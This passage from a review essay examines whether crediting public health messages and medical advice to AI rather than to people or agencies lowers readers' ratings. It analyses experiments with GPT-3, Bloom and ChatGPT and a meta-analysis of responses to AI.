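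Readers may still hold the human sender responsible when software could have helped with a message. Hancock and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which readers still blamed writers for spelling errors even though spell-checking software existed to catch them. By analogy, a parent who finds a wrong date in the measles post would blame the department. But Hancock and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung in which participants shifted some of the blame to the software. When a conversation about a task went badly, they held their partner less responsible if the chat system had been suggesting replies, even though a person still chose what to send. Hancock and colleagues therefore leave open whether people see the AI as a filter on a human sender, an independent social agent or something in between.

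The tool view is harder to apply when a patient asks a general-purpose chatbot about a rash, because no other person is trying to tell the patient anything. Hancock and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition, along with assistants such as Siri and Alexa, because the software does not represent another individual. If the tool view were extended to these cases and the source were whoever starts the generation, the patient would, oddly, be the source of the medical advice they receive.

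Their definition also covers only communication between individuals, so it leaves out public posts. *Rethinking Communication in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* covers both interpersonal and mass communication, and describes AI as either a mediator or a communicator in each. Under that scheme, the measles post is mass communication with AI as mediator, and the midnight chat is closer to a conversation with AI as communicator.

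### The model as a communicator

The communicator view goes back to experiments that Clifford Nass and his colleagues began in the 1990s. They repeated experiments on how people treat one another, with a computer in place of one of the people. People who had just worked with a computer rated it more favorably when it asked for the rating than when a different computer did, much as people soften criticism when they give it face to face. Afterwards they denied having been polite. Nass et al. (1996) looked for the smallest set of cues that would make people treat a computer as a teammate, and expected a shared team identity and a result that depended on both partners to be enough. The general claim, known as "computers are social actors", is that people apply social rules to machines out of habit, even though they know the machines are not people.

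Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, concluded that people respond to a computer as an independent source of information, rather than to the people who programmed it. In their first experiment, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but some were told they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people always treated a computer as a stand-in for its programmer, both groups should have responded the same way, but their responses differed. In a second experiment, an imagined person elsewhere on the network replaced the programmer, and the responses again differed.

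The same result also shows how easily the perceived source can change. Participants responded differently to an identical interaction once the experimenters mentioned a human behind the screen. A sentence under a health post might likewise lead readers to see either a person or a machine as the source.

Later scholars turned this work into a field called human-machine communication, which studies people communicating with machines as well as through them. Guzman and Lewis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Communication*, argue that communicative AI does not fit theories built around two humans. They propose studying its functional aspect (how people make sense of a device as a communicator), its relational aspect (how people relate to it and, through it, to themselves and others), and its metaphysical aspect (what happens to the boundaries between human, machine and communication).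 According to *Toward an Agent Agnostic Transmission Model*, much earlier research assigned the roles of sender and receiver to humans and left machines to encode, decode and carry the message. Research designed that way would not detect a machine acting as a sender.

Language models strengthen the case because they communicate in language, the medium people most associate with minds. *LLMorphism* (2026) argues that for most of history nearly all open-ended, responsive language came from human speakers, so it is plausible that people assume a mind behind any fluent reply. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a much weaker requirement. It uses a sociological definition that counts anything whose behavior influences others within a social system as a social actor, and it states that calling a model one implies neither consciousness nor moral agency.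 Language models clearly meet this definition, but a share-trading program probably would too, so meeting it does not settle whom a parent credits with the measles post.

Critics have also doubted the older evidence, much of which Byron Reeves and Nass presented in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*. In a review of the book, Paul Dourish gives the example of reading an annoying newspaper article and throwing the paper away. The reader is angry at whoever wrote the article and throws away the newspaper only because it is at hand. Ratings can be ambiguous in a similar way. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) describes earlier work in which people rated irony from a simple AI system as about as ironic and intentional as irony from a human. They may have been applying human habits without thinking, or treating the machine as an extension of its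 programmer. The high ratings fit both explanations, so they don't show whether the tool view or the communicator view is right.

The evidence may also be out of date. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) cites recent work finding that the paradigm's core assumption still holds, but notes that it may no longer apply well to desktop computers. If people stopped treating desktop computers socially because they got used to them, they may eventually stop treating chatbots socially too.

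Dehnert and Mongeau (2022), in *Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, define AI-based persuasion as an AI generating, augmenting or modifying a message designed to convince people and transmitting it to them. They distinguish "thin" AI, where there are few or no signs of a machine and communication is limited and indirect, from "thick" AI, where the machine's presence is obvious and people interact with it directly. The unlabeled measles post is thin, and the tool view describes it well. A chatbot on the department's website is thick, and findings about computers as social actors are more relevant to it. An experiment that puts an AI label on a static paragraph falls between the two, because readers know that a machine was involved but don't interact with it. Its results may therefore not carry over to conversations.

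### Whom the audience has in mind

Natale (2021), in *Communicating through or communicating with*, reviews two books on human-machine communication and notes that an AI system can be both the channel and the producer of a message. He adds that the person involved partly decides whether something counts as a communicator or only as a channel. Researchers use the term source orientation for who or what people think they are communicating with. The concept suits the study of source effects, which has always defined the source by the audience's perception. On this view, a researcher should find out who or what parents think is the source of the measles post, whether or not the model is "really" its source.

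People can give varied answers to this question. Andrea Guzman interviewed users of voice assistants such as Siri and found that they all thought they were talking to technology, but some heard the voice of the phone itself and others heard an assistant separate from the phone. In 2019, interviewers in the Netherlands had 24 people use customer-service chatbots and then asked what was at the other end. Two women, aged 67 and 78, thought they had been communicating with a person, in one case a police officer called Wout. The other 22 concluded that it was automated, and described it as a robot, a digital assistant, a set of algorithms or a server. The bots sometimes introduced themselves as bots, but several people paid attention to that line only when the interviewer asked about it. These simple programs often failed to answer the question, which was one clue that they were automated, and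 a fluent language model provides fewer such clues.

In a 2014 model by Solomon and Wash, a user can be aware that a company made the software without paying attention to the company, and can pay attention to the company without engaging with it. For example, most parents probably know that software has developers, but few are likely to be thinking about them while reading about measles.

Readers also form beliefs about the source when nobody names one. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) gave student teachers feedback on their work without naming its source, then asked them what source they inferred. The study's reasons for this apply equally to health messages. People cannot reliably identify AI-generated text, and when a person and a model write together, readers cannot verify a label. Readers of an unlabeled leaflet are therefore a poor "no AI" comparison group if half of them suspect a chatbot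 wrote it.

Asking people whom they have in mind has its own weaknesses. If social responses to computers are automatic, as Reeves and Nass believed, people cannot report them accurately. The question may also lead a reader who never thought about the author to come up with one. An experimenter can reduce this problem by asking an open question after the ratings, such as "Who was this message from?", instead of offering a list that already includes "AI".

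The perceived source of a message can also differ from whoever is responsible for it. If a department invents a nurse and parents believe she is real, she is the perceived source, but the department is still responsible for the advice. The tool view better explains that responsibility, while the audience view is the right one for predicting source effects. Within the audience view, the communicator view becomes a testable claim that some audiences, especially in conversation, think of the machine itself as the source.

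### Can a speaker without intentions be trustworthy?

The concept of expertise applies to a language model fairly easily, since anyone can count how often its medical answers are right. Trustworthiness is harder to apply, because it seems to require a speaker that has beliefs and can choose whether to voice them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, notes that definitions of both often rest on intention and belief, which do not apply straightforwardly to such systems. Dehnert and Mongeau's definition of persuasion largely avoids this problem, because it requires a message designed to convince people but does not specify who must have that aim.

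A speaker with no interests might seem to be the ideal source of information, because it has nothing to sell and no employer to please. In Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's terms, it could have a knowledge bias, because its training texts might be one-sided, but not a reporting bias, because it has no motive to distort what it reports.

The people who develop and prompt a language model have interests that affect what it writes. The developer decides what to train the model to do and usually earns money when people use it. The person who writes the prompt decides what the message will argue. Hancock and colleagues treat the goal that an AI system optimizes as a separate dimension of AI-mediated communication, and their examples include making the sender appear trustworthy. Lim and Schmälzle point out that the same technology could help the CDC or someone promoting cigarettes. A reader who wants to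 correct for reporting bias therefore needs to know who gave the instructions, and can't learn that from the label "AI-generated".

In Birnbaum and Stegner's used-car experiments, people adjusted more for an examiner's friendship with the buyer or seller when the examiner was more skilled. Someone who reads an anonymous AI-written text is like a buyer who hears a skilled mechanic's estimate without knowing whose friend the mechanic is. The text reflects the model's skill and the interests of whoever prompted it, so a single trustworthiness score for "the AI" mixes judgements of both. Goodwill is also split between the model, which can produce caring sentences, and the department, which has the duty of care.

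A source effect, however, requires only that readers perceive a source as trustworthy or untrustworthy. *LLMorphism* cites several studies in which users attributed mental states to language models, including capacities for experience. People may therefore judge a model's honesty whether or not it has any. In a series of experiments with 1,668 participants, people saw artificial agents as having no goals of their own, and thought more about how the agents acted than why. Messages from these agents worked better when they matched this view by focusing on how to do something instead of why to do it. The pattern depended on how much the agent could learn by itself. If this holds in health communication, a chatbot may be better at explaining how to take a tablet than at giving reasons to take it.

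The ratings can be hard to interpret. When the Dutch interviewers asked people to score the chatbots from 1 to 10, one man gave a chatbot 9 for friendly and 1 for personal. Others said that a word like "social" did not apply to a bot, or scored the bot against what one can expect of a computer. A reader who rates an AI 4 out of 7 for "honest" may therefore find it moderately honest, or may find the question meaningless and have chosen the midpoint. Offering "does not apply" as an answer would distinguish the two cases.

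### An experiment with eight named senders

Readers may respond partly to whether they can tell who is speaking. For *Who do we follow online?*, Li and Shi (2025) recruited 810 people through the online panel Prolific and randomly assigned each person one of eight senders: a parent, a friend, a colleague, a doctor, a health influencer, a news agency, Wikipedia or an AI chatbot. They asked participants to imagine that a message came from that sender, then showed them a social media post of fewer than 100 words. Two of the four posts argued for and against "16:8" fasting, which limits eating to eight hours a day. The other two recommended morning exercise and advised against evening exercise. Li and Shi adapted the texts from health and government websites and matched them for length, tone and readability.

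They classed the first six senders as identifiable and the last two as diffuse, because a Wikipedia entry or a chatbot's answer has no visible individual author. Source credibility theory predicts that readers will be more willing to follow advice from an identifiable sender, because they can hold that sender accountable and judge the sender's expertise. By contrast, the persuasion knowledge model holds that people resist when they notice someone trying to influence them, so they might resist a chatbot less because it has no visible persuader.

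After reading, participants chose one of four statements ranging from refusing the advice to taking it, which Li and Shi reduced to a yes-or-no measure of intention. Participants also rated the source's expertise, trustworthiness and attractiveness, which Li and Shi combined into one measure of credibility. They did not score goodwill separately. Other questions measured attention, comprehension and reactance (the irritation people feel when they think someone is manipulating them). The table shows how many percentage points of each difference Li and Shi could trace to credibility and reactance.

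| Comparison | Total difference in intention | Through higher credibility | Through lower reactance | Through neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable senders over Wikipedia and chatbots | 16.6 | 3.6 | None detected | 13.5 |
| Parents, friends and colleagues over doctors, influencers and news agencies | 15.8 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 6.8 (P = 0.07) |

The parts do not add up exactly because the analysis also included small, non-significant paths, such as those through attention and comprehension. Before Li and Shi adjusted for participants' characteristics, the advantage of identifiable senders was 13.2 points, a d of at least 0.26. This is in the same range as the larger vaccine effects that Baxter-King and colleagues found.

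In Li and Shi's study, credibility accounted for about a fifth of the difference that identifiability made, and most of the difference was not explained by anything they measured. These results do not support their conclusion that identifiability works mainly through credibility. Even the estimate of a fifth is uncertain, because they randomized the sender but not the credibility ratings, so participants may have rated a source as more credible because they liked its advice.

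The headline comparison is also weaker evidence about chatbots than it seems. It combines the chatbot with Wikipedia, at roughly 100 people per sender, so it provides no separate estimate for AI. Much of the identifiable senders' advantage comes from parents, friends and colleagues. If the eight groups were about equal in size, the two differences together imply that these three beat the chatbot and Wikipedia by nearly 25 points, while doctors, influencers and news agencies did so by only about 9. Li and Shi do not test the smaller gap. Identifiability was also not the only difference between the two sets of senders, since five of the six identifiable senders were individual people. The researchers checked that participants had noticed the sender's name but, as they acknowledge, never asked how identifiable or close the sender seemed.

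The setting was also artificial. Participants only imagined the sender, and the consent form stated that the posts were not verified medical advice. Diet and exercise tips are low-stakes, which may help explain why a friend outperformed a doctor. Li and Shi compare their result with a trial in which text-message reminders raised adherence to a COVID-19 vaccination policy by 4.9 points, but that trial measured behavior, whereas agreeing to a diet tip in a survey requires no action. Some subgroup results are hard to believe. The advantage of identifiable senders was 65 points larger among people with chronic conditions than among others, which more likely reflects small subgroups than a real difference of that size.

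The experiment gives a health department some reason to put its name on what it publishes. But each participant saw only one sender, and none read a post that a doctor or public agency had used a chatbot to write. An experiment that varied the sender's name and the AI label independently could show whether a known name keeps its advantage once readers learn that a model wrote the message.

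## Does an AI label lower ratings of a public health message?

An AI label lowers ratings slightly on average, though some experiments find almost no drop. The relevant experiments use campaign messages and short information texts like those a health department publishes. Nearly all of them measure how effective, strong, correct or trustworthy the text seems to readers.

Some studies test the writing by showing readers unlabeled texts by a model and by people and asking which are better. Others test the label by showing readers the same text attributed to different sources. Readers can rate a model's text highly when it is unlabeled and still rate it poorly when it is labeled as AI-generated.

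### GPT-3 against the CDC

Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) made both comparisons in *Working with AI to persuade*, with messages urging people to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its training text ended in 2019, so it included nothing about COVID-19.

Most of what GPT-3 wrote was unusable. A message counted as usable if, without any edits, it was accurate, relevant and clearly trying to persuade. Simple prompts such as "You should get a COVID-19 vaccine because:" produced 4 usable messages in 30 attempts. Adding two sample public health messages to the prompt produced 16 in 52, and a version of GPT-3 built to follow instructions produced 2 in 10. One unusable message warned about rubella, and another described an approved nasal spray against COVID-19 that did not exist. The researchers chose ten usable messages to represent the model's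 best work and compared them with ten messages from the CDC's social media posts and communication toolkit, which they did not filter.

The researchers then recruited 852 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one message with no source given, rated its perceived effectiveness ("This message made me stop and think") and argument strength on five-point scales, and reported their attitude toward vaccination. GPT-3's messages scored slightly higher on all three measures. Vaccinated readers gave them 3.77 for effectiveness, against 3.73 for the CDC's, and unvaccinated readers gave them 2.98, against 2.73. Ratings differed far more by readers' vaccination status than by who wrote the message. The study compared GPT-3's best drafts with the CDC's ordinary messages, so it doesn't show how GPT-3's typical drafts would have done.

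In the next experiment, 1,496 people each read one of the same 20 messages, lightly edited to remove clues to the source, such as CDC links. The researchers randomly credited each message to the CDC, a doctor or AI, or gave no source, regardless of who had written it. The table shows the average effectiveness ratings.

| Label shown | Messages the CDC wrote | Messages GPT-3 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.42 | 3.61 |
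| AI | 3.45 | 3.28 |
| CDC | 3.59 | 3.50 |
| Doctor | 3.45 | 3.47 |

Without labels, GPT-3's messages were again rated higher than the CDC's. With accurate labels the order reversed: CDC messages credited to the CDC were rated 3.59, and GPT-3 messages credited to AI were rated 3.28. These results are compatible because unlabeled ratings reflect only how the messages read, while labeled ratings also reflect what people think of the CDC and of AI. For an agency that discloses its use of AI, the labeled ratings are the relevant ones.

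The AI label lowered ratings only for the messages that GPT-3 had written, by 0.33 points (d of about 0.35). It made no difference to ratings of the CDC's own messages. This is odd for a source effect, because readers know only what the label tells them, so the true author should not matter. Perhaps the label led readers to notice quirks in GPT-3's writing. Chance may also have contributed, since each combination of author and label had only about 190 readers on average and there were only ten messages of each kind. Averaged over both sets of messages, the AI label lowered ratings by about 0.15 points compared with no label (d of about 0.15). No statistical test showed that the doctor label did better than the AI label, and readers' attitudes toward vaccination were similar whichever label they saw.

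Readers also rated their trust in the source named on their message, averaging 3.98 out of 5 for doctors, 3.77 for the CDC and 3.10 for AI. Karinshak and colleagues found that the AI-labeled messages were rated highest after a statistical adjustment for trust, and concluded that low trust in AI explains the label's low ratings. The adjustment is hard to interpret because it in effect compares people who trust AI unusually much with people who trust doctors unusually little, and the two groups probably differ in other ways, including how they feel about vaccines.

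The researchers also excluded 120 participants who failed a manipulation check, meaning they could not say who the message came from. This makes sense if the aim is to learn how a label affects readers who notice it, but a real audience includes people who don't.

### A tenth of a point on vaping messages

Lim and Schmälzle's vaping-prevention experiments, published in final form in 2024, used only true source labels. The abstract reports "a slight bias against AI-generated messages" once readers knew the source, but the evidence for that bias is weak.

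The model was Bloom, an open-source system that writes by continuing the user's text. The researchers generated 500 messages with it and drew 15 at random. They compared these with 15 human tweets, drawn at random from those that used hashtags such as #quitvaping and had been retweeted at least once. The random draw makes this a fairer test of the model's writing than ten hand-picked messages, though ordinary tweets are a less demanding comparison than CDC posts.

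In the first experiment, 142 people aged 18 to 24, mostly students, rated how much each of the 30 messages put them off vaping, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 70 of them, every message began with an accurate label, either "AI-Generated Message" or "Human-Generated Tweet". The other 72 saw no labels.

| | No labels | Labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's messages | 4.31 | 4.23 | −0.08 (P = 0.42) |
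| Human tweets | 4.18 | 4.21 | +0.03 (P = 0.82) |
| Bloom's lead over the tweets | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.10 (P = 0.031) |

The figures in the last row come from a statistical model and differ slightly from simple subtraction. Neither of the first two changes is statistically significant, but the interaction in the last row is, meaning that the gap between the two kinds of message was smaller when readers saw labels. An interaction can be significant even when neither of its parts is, because every reader rated both kinds of message. Some readers give higher ratings than others in general, and subtracting each reader's rating of one kind from their rating of the other removes this difference, which is much of the noise when 70 people are compared with 72 others.

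The claim of bias is therefore based on a difference of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Lim and Schmälzle's preprint reports the same interaction as F(1,140) = 4.73, with an eta-squared of 0.0018, meaning that it accounts for 0.18% of the variation in ratings. Wilson and Sherrell's benchmark for source effects, which is probably inflated, was 9%, or 50 times as much. Lim and Schmälzle call their effects small and far weaker than source effects in other fields. Readers who saw the labels rated the human and AI tweets about equally, so the "bias" is the loss of a small lead that the AI tweets had without labels.

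The researchers also changed some of the plans they had registered in advance. They added online recruits to the planned student sample, dropped one of the four rating statements to match earlier work, and switched to a different statistical test. The registered test also gave P = 0.031, so the switch made no difference. The other changes had reasonable motives, but with different choices, a result this close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 might not have been significant.

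Participants also ranked the 30 messages from best to worst, and labels had no detectable effect on the rankings (P = 0.59). Bloom's messages ranked slightly ahead of the tweets in both groups, by a median of 0.87 places without labels and 0.6 places with them.

The second experiment used the same messages with 183 adults of all ages, and labels did not lower the ratings of the AI messages. Bloom's messages averaged 4.08 without labels and 4.10 with them, and the tweets averaged 3.92 and 4.00. To test whether people who dislike AI would rate labeled AI messages lower, the researchers asked participants how much they agreed with eight statements such as "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence".

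The labels' effect varied with readers' wariness of AI, but in an unexpected direction (three-way interaction, b = −0.14, P = 0.018). With labels, Bloom's lead over the tweets was smaller among the least wary readers (0.07, compared with 0.24 without labels) and larger among the most wary (0.13, compared with 0.08). Lim and Schmälzle suggest that wary readers may have examined the content of labeled messages more closely. But much of the pattern came from the tweets. The only significant change in any group's ratings was that the least wary readers rated human tweets 0.34 higher when they saw the labels. Participants also answered the questions about AI after reading the messages, so the labels may have influenced their answers.

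The clearest sign of a penalty came when participants picked the five best messages. The study's model estimated that a reader of average wariness chose about 2.6 Bloom messages without labels and 2.1 with them (P = 0.023). This was a follow-up comparison, made after the planned test found that wariness did not change the effect of labels on these choices. Still, a campaign team also picks a few messages from many, and a label might matter more in that choice than when people rate one message at a time.

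### A flu vaccine text under four names

Beckmann, Link and Bachl (2025), in *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, tested the writing and the label in separate studies. In the first, 294 German residents read eight unlabeled arguments for flu vaccination. ChatGPT, running on a version of GPT-3, wrote four of them, and the other four came from German health institutions, including the Standing Committee on Vaccination (STIKO), which issues the country's vaccine recommendations. For each of four themes, the researchers randomly selected one argument by ChatGPT and one from the institutions.

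Readers rated the experts' arguments higher than ChatGPT's for both strength (3.59 vs. 3.35 out of 5) and correctness (3.81 vs. 3.68). The whole difference came from two themes, protecting the community and reducing one's own risk. Ratings did not differ significantly on the other two, protection against serious illness and protecting the health care system.

This contradicts the earlier American results, most likely because the two teams selected their texts differently. Beckmann and colleagues point out that the American team had given its model expert messages to imitate. The American team had also kept only the best outputs, whereas the German team used a random selection. The results of unlabeled comparisons depend heavily on the model, prompt and human texts used, and models have improved greatly since GPT-3. Results on labels may stay valid longer, since they depend on what readers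 believe about AI.

In the label experiment, 1,029 people read the same text, the experts' argument about reducing one's own risk. Only the name below it differed, and a short explanation told readers who the named author was.

| Label | Argument strength | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| STIKO | 3.57 | 4.13 |
| No label | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| STIKO with ChatGPT | 3.32 | 3.70 |
| ChatGPT | 3.17 | 3.59 |

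Crediting ChatGPT significantly lowered ratings of the message's strength and correctness compared with no label, with a d of about 0.25 for each. The gap was larger compared with the STIKO label, with a d of about 0.4 for strength and 0.6 for correctness. The paper's text reports the same 0.40-point gap in correctness for three different comparisons, which looks like a copying error, since the averages give gaps of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.24 points.

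Compared with the unlabeled text, STIKO's name raised perceived correctness by 0.30 and ChatGPT's name lowered it by 0.24. The increase does not fit well with Kumkale and Albarracín's finding that a credible source adds nothing to an unsigned message, though they measured persuasion and this experiment measured ratings. The decrease also differs from the result of Karinshak and colleagues, who found that an AI label did no harm to messages the CDC had written, because the text in this experiment was also written by human experts.

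The joint label matters most for health departments because it best describes how they would use a model. Readers rated "STIKO with ChatGPT" significantly below STIKO alone, and not significantly above ChatGPT alone. Disclosing AI help therefore removed most of the advantage of the committee's name. People with more trust in STIKO or in science showed a larger gap between the expert label and the ChatGPT label. Trust in AI, which averaged only 2.32 out of 5, did not affect any of the gaps.

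The sample was older and much better educated than the German population, and about half had never used AI such as ChatGPT. The experiment used only one text, so the size of the penalty may differ for other texts. Beckmann and colleagues excluded 130 people who misidentified the label, so their estimates apply to readers who remembered it.

### An AI narrator

In *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults*, Alber, Askay and colleagues (2025) showed 500 American adults a video in which a narrator describes being addicted to flavored vapes. The video ends with a call to stop the sale of flavored tobacco. The narrator's voice came from PlayHT, a voice generator, and viewers saw only the spoken words on a plain background. The paper calls the video AI-generated but does not name a model as the script's author, so the study tests responses to an AI voice more than to AI writing.

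All participants watched the same video. Afterwards, the researchers told some that the narrator was AI, some that it was human, and some that nobody knew which it was. They told the rest nothing about the narrator.

| Rating | Told AI | Told human | Told unknown | Told nothing | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.65 | 3.35 | 3.60 | 0.001 |
| Message credibility (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.07 | 4.19 | 0.29 |
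| Perceived effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.51 | 3.75 | 3.71 | 3.79 | 0.14 |
| Dislike of the video (1 to 7) | 3.22 | 2.73 | 3.08 | 2.82 | 0.07 |

Only the speaker rating differed significantly. It averaged 20 qualities, such as "expert", "trustworthy" and "has my interest at heart", so it roughly measures source credibility. People told that the narrator was AI rated the narrator 0.40 points lower than people told it was human, and 0.35 lower than people told nothing. Ratings were nearly the same with a human label (3.65) as with no label (3.60), which suggests that most viewers assumed the narrator was human, or at least did not object to the one they heard. In written comments, only 3 of the 125 viewers told nothing mentioned that the voice was AI, compared with 14 of the 116 in the AI group.

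Viewers thus thought less of the speaker but not clearly less of the message. The three other results don't prove that the label had no effect. The AI group gave the worst average rating on every measure, and with about 125 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of d = 0.2. The drop in message credibility compared with no label was about that size (d of about 0.18).

The timing of the disclosure may also have protected the message. These viewers learned about the AI only after hearing the whole story, when knowing the source is less likely to bias how people judge the arguments. Other researchers have varied the timing of disclosure directly, with messages from the CDC.

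### A note that most readers missed

In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between ratings of nutrition advice with a plain AI note and without one. They recruited German adults to match the population in age, gender and education. On 30 September 2024, they had asked the free version of ChatGPT common questions about diets, supplements and snacks. A nutritional scientist checked the three answers for accuracy, and the researchers used them unchanged. Each of the 774 participants in the main analysis read one answer, and half of them saw a note below it attributing the text to ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence.

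On seven-point scales, people who got the note rated the text's trustworthiness at 5.21, compared with 5.38 for people who did not (d = 0.14, confidence interval −0.01 to 0.28, P = 0.061). Differences in interest, understanding, intention to follow the advice and willingness to share it were smaller still, from −0.03 to 0.07. When the analysis also included 54 people who had said their answers should not count, the drop in trustworthiness was significant (d = 0.15, P = 0.030). The borderline result does not rule out an effect of labels on trust. The confidence interval includes the d of about 0.25 that Beckmann and colleagues found, so both German experiments may reflect the same modest penalty.

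More surprisingly, only 159 of the 383 people who got the note (41.5%) later said that the text had named its author, and only 135 of them named ChatGPT or AI. Some may have seen the note and forgotten it, since they had to write a message to a friend about the text before they were asked. Either way, Eysenbach and Köhler saw a similar pattern when they watched people search for health information and then asked where the answers had come from.

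If the note affected only the people who noticed it, a d of 0.14 across the whole group would mean a d of about 0.34 among them. But König and colleagues found no significant difference in trustworthiness between people who noticed the note, people who missed it and people who never got one (P = 0.12). People who noticed it were less willing to share the text than people who missed it (3.34 against 3.83 out of 7). However, people were not assigned to notice the note, and those who did were better educated and knew more about nutrition, which may have made them choosier about what they share.

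People also rarely mentioned AI when they passed the information on. Of the 569 people who wrote a message when asked to summarize the text for a friend, 17 mentioned AI, although about half of the 569 had never seen the label. Two of the 17 refused to summarize the text because they distrusted AI. Someone who gets a nutrition tip this way will probably see the friend who sent it as the source.

Each d below measures the effect of an AI label versus no label on a common scale, which makes the experiments easier to compare. It is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, and a negative d means the label lowered the rating.

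| Experiment | Text | Rating | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karinshak and colleagues | Vaccine messages by GPT-3 | Effectiveness | −0.35 |
| Karinshak and colleagues | Vaccine messages by the CDC | Effectiveness | +0.03 |
| Lim and Schmälzle, young adults | Vaping messages by Bloom | Effectiveness | −0.10 |
| Lim and Schmälzle, all adults | Vaping messages by Bloom | Effectiveness | +0.02 |
| Beckmann and colleagues | Flu vaccine argument by experts | Strength | −0.25 |
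| Alber and colleagues | Tobacco video with an AI voice | Message credibility | −0.18 |
| König and colleagues | Nutrition texts by ChatGPT | Trustworthiness | −0.14 |

The experiments used different ratings, so averaging the column would mean little. None of the experiments in the table found a large penalty or a meaningful advantage for the AI label. The two largest drops came from experiments that excluded people who could not recall the label. Among the experiments that kept such people, only the tobacco study had a sizable result, and its researchers announced the narrator's identity as a separate piece of information.

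### How general is the penalty?

Five research teams are too few to support a general rule. A much larger body of work examines how people respond to AI when a human is the alternative. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 172 studies with 76,142 participants, reported in 72 articles published from 2002 to 2023. The average effect was d = −0.21, so people responded somewhat less favorably to AI.

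The confidence interval around that average runs from −0.29 to −0.14, so there is little doubt that the average is negative. The prediction interval is far wider, from −1.20 to 0.78. A confidence interval describes how precisely researchers know the average, while a prediction interval describes where the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall:

prediction interval ≈ average ± 1.97 × √(SE² + τ²)

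SE is the standard error of the average, here 0.038, and τ² (tau-squared) is the variance of the true effects across settings, here 0.25. Almost all of the interval's width comes from τ², so adding more studies of the same kind would hardly narrow it. If the true effects follow a bell curve with an average of −0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.5, people respond better to AI than to a human in about a third of settings, and the advantage for AI is 0.2 or more in about a fifth. A manager who knows only the average therefore can't predict well how an AI label will affect a particular message.

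Much of the variation comes from combining studies of management, entertainment, investing, law and health care, with AI ranging from algorithms to robots. The 55 health care effects, out of 440 in total, averaged −0.19, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06). Effects may vary less for static health texts than across the whole collection. The experiments in the table above fall within a much narrower range, but there are too few of them to be sure.

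Some differences between groups of studies are relevant to health messages. The effect was −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and about zero when it was not, which fits the large gap between STIKO and ChatGPT. The effect was also smaller in studies from 2020 on (−0.12) than in those from 2015 to 2019 (−0.42). People's thoughts about AI were less negative (−0.11) than their feelings about it (−0.31), similar to the tobacco study, where the speaker's rating fell more than the message's. The studies differ in many ways, so these comparisons cannot show which feature caused the difference.

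The result for autonomy is the hardest to reconcile with the experiments on health messages. The average effect was close to zero (−0.05) when AI had limited autonomy and −0.28 when it had extensive autonomy. If that held for health messages, readers would hardly mind a post that an agency's staff drafted with a model and checked themselves. Yet when Beckmann and colleagues told readers that STIKO had worked with ChatGPT, readers rated the committee's text 0.25 points lower for strength and 0.43 points lower for correctness than when it carried STIKO's name alone.

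## How is the same medical advice judged when it is credited to a clinician or to AI?

On average, people rate the same personal medical advice somewhat lower when they think it came from AI than when they think it came from a doctor or nurse. In two experiments, telling people that a doctor had revised the AI's answers did not close the gap. Experiments on personal advice compare AI with clinicians because someone who wants to know whether their chest pain is dangerous would normally ask a licensed professional, who has years of training, can ask follow-up questions and may lose the license for careless advice. By contrast, readers may not care much who drafted a health department's flu leaflet for everyone.

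### A doctor, a chatbot, or a chatbot with a doctor's edits

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments with 2,280 people in total. A physician wrote four questions a patient might ask on a digital health platform, about quitting smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia (a fear of places that seem hard to escape) and acid reflux. ChatGPT 3.5 answered each question, and a physician then edited the answers, added information and checked them for accuracy.

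Every participant read the same four exchanges. One group was told that a licensed doctor had answered, another that an AI-supported chatbot had, and another that a doctor had revised and supplemented a chatbot's answers. The last description was true for all participants.

The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, who used seven-point scales. The second had 1,230 British adults, matched to the national population in age, gender and ethnicity, who used five-point scales and also said how willing they would be to follow the advice. The table shows how much the doctor's label raised each rating compared with the other two labels, as Cohen's d.

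| Rating | Doctor over chatbot, experiment 1 | Doctor over chatbot with doctor's edits, experiment 1 | Doctor over either AI label, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.28 | 0.29 | At least 0.21 |
| Empathy | 0.27 | 0.26 | At least 0.21 |
| Comprehensibility | No detectable difference | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Willingness to follow | Not asked | Not asked | At least 0.31 |

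An effect of d = 0.31 means that if we picked one person at random from those who saw the doctor's label and one from those who saw an AI label, the first would be more willing to follow the advice about 59 times in 100. The gap is small, but it appeared in both experiments, which used different scales and populations.

In the first experiment, ratings of reliability and empathy did not differ significantly between advice credited to the chatbot alone and advice credited to the chatbot with a doctor's edits. Beckmann and colleagues got a similar result when they credited a flu vaccine argument jointly to Germany's vaccination committee and ChatGPT. The wording of the label may matter, though. The label in the first experiment presented the chatbot as the author and the doctor as its editor. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when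 the researchers assured them that humans would keep the final decision.

Ratings of comprehensibility did not differ between the labels. Participants therefore seem to have doubted specifically whether the AI-labelled advice was right and whether anyone cared, rather than simply disliking AI and marking it down on everything.

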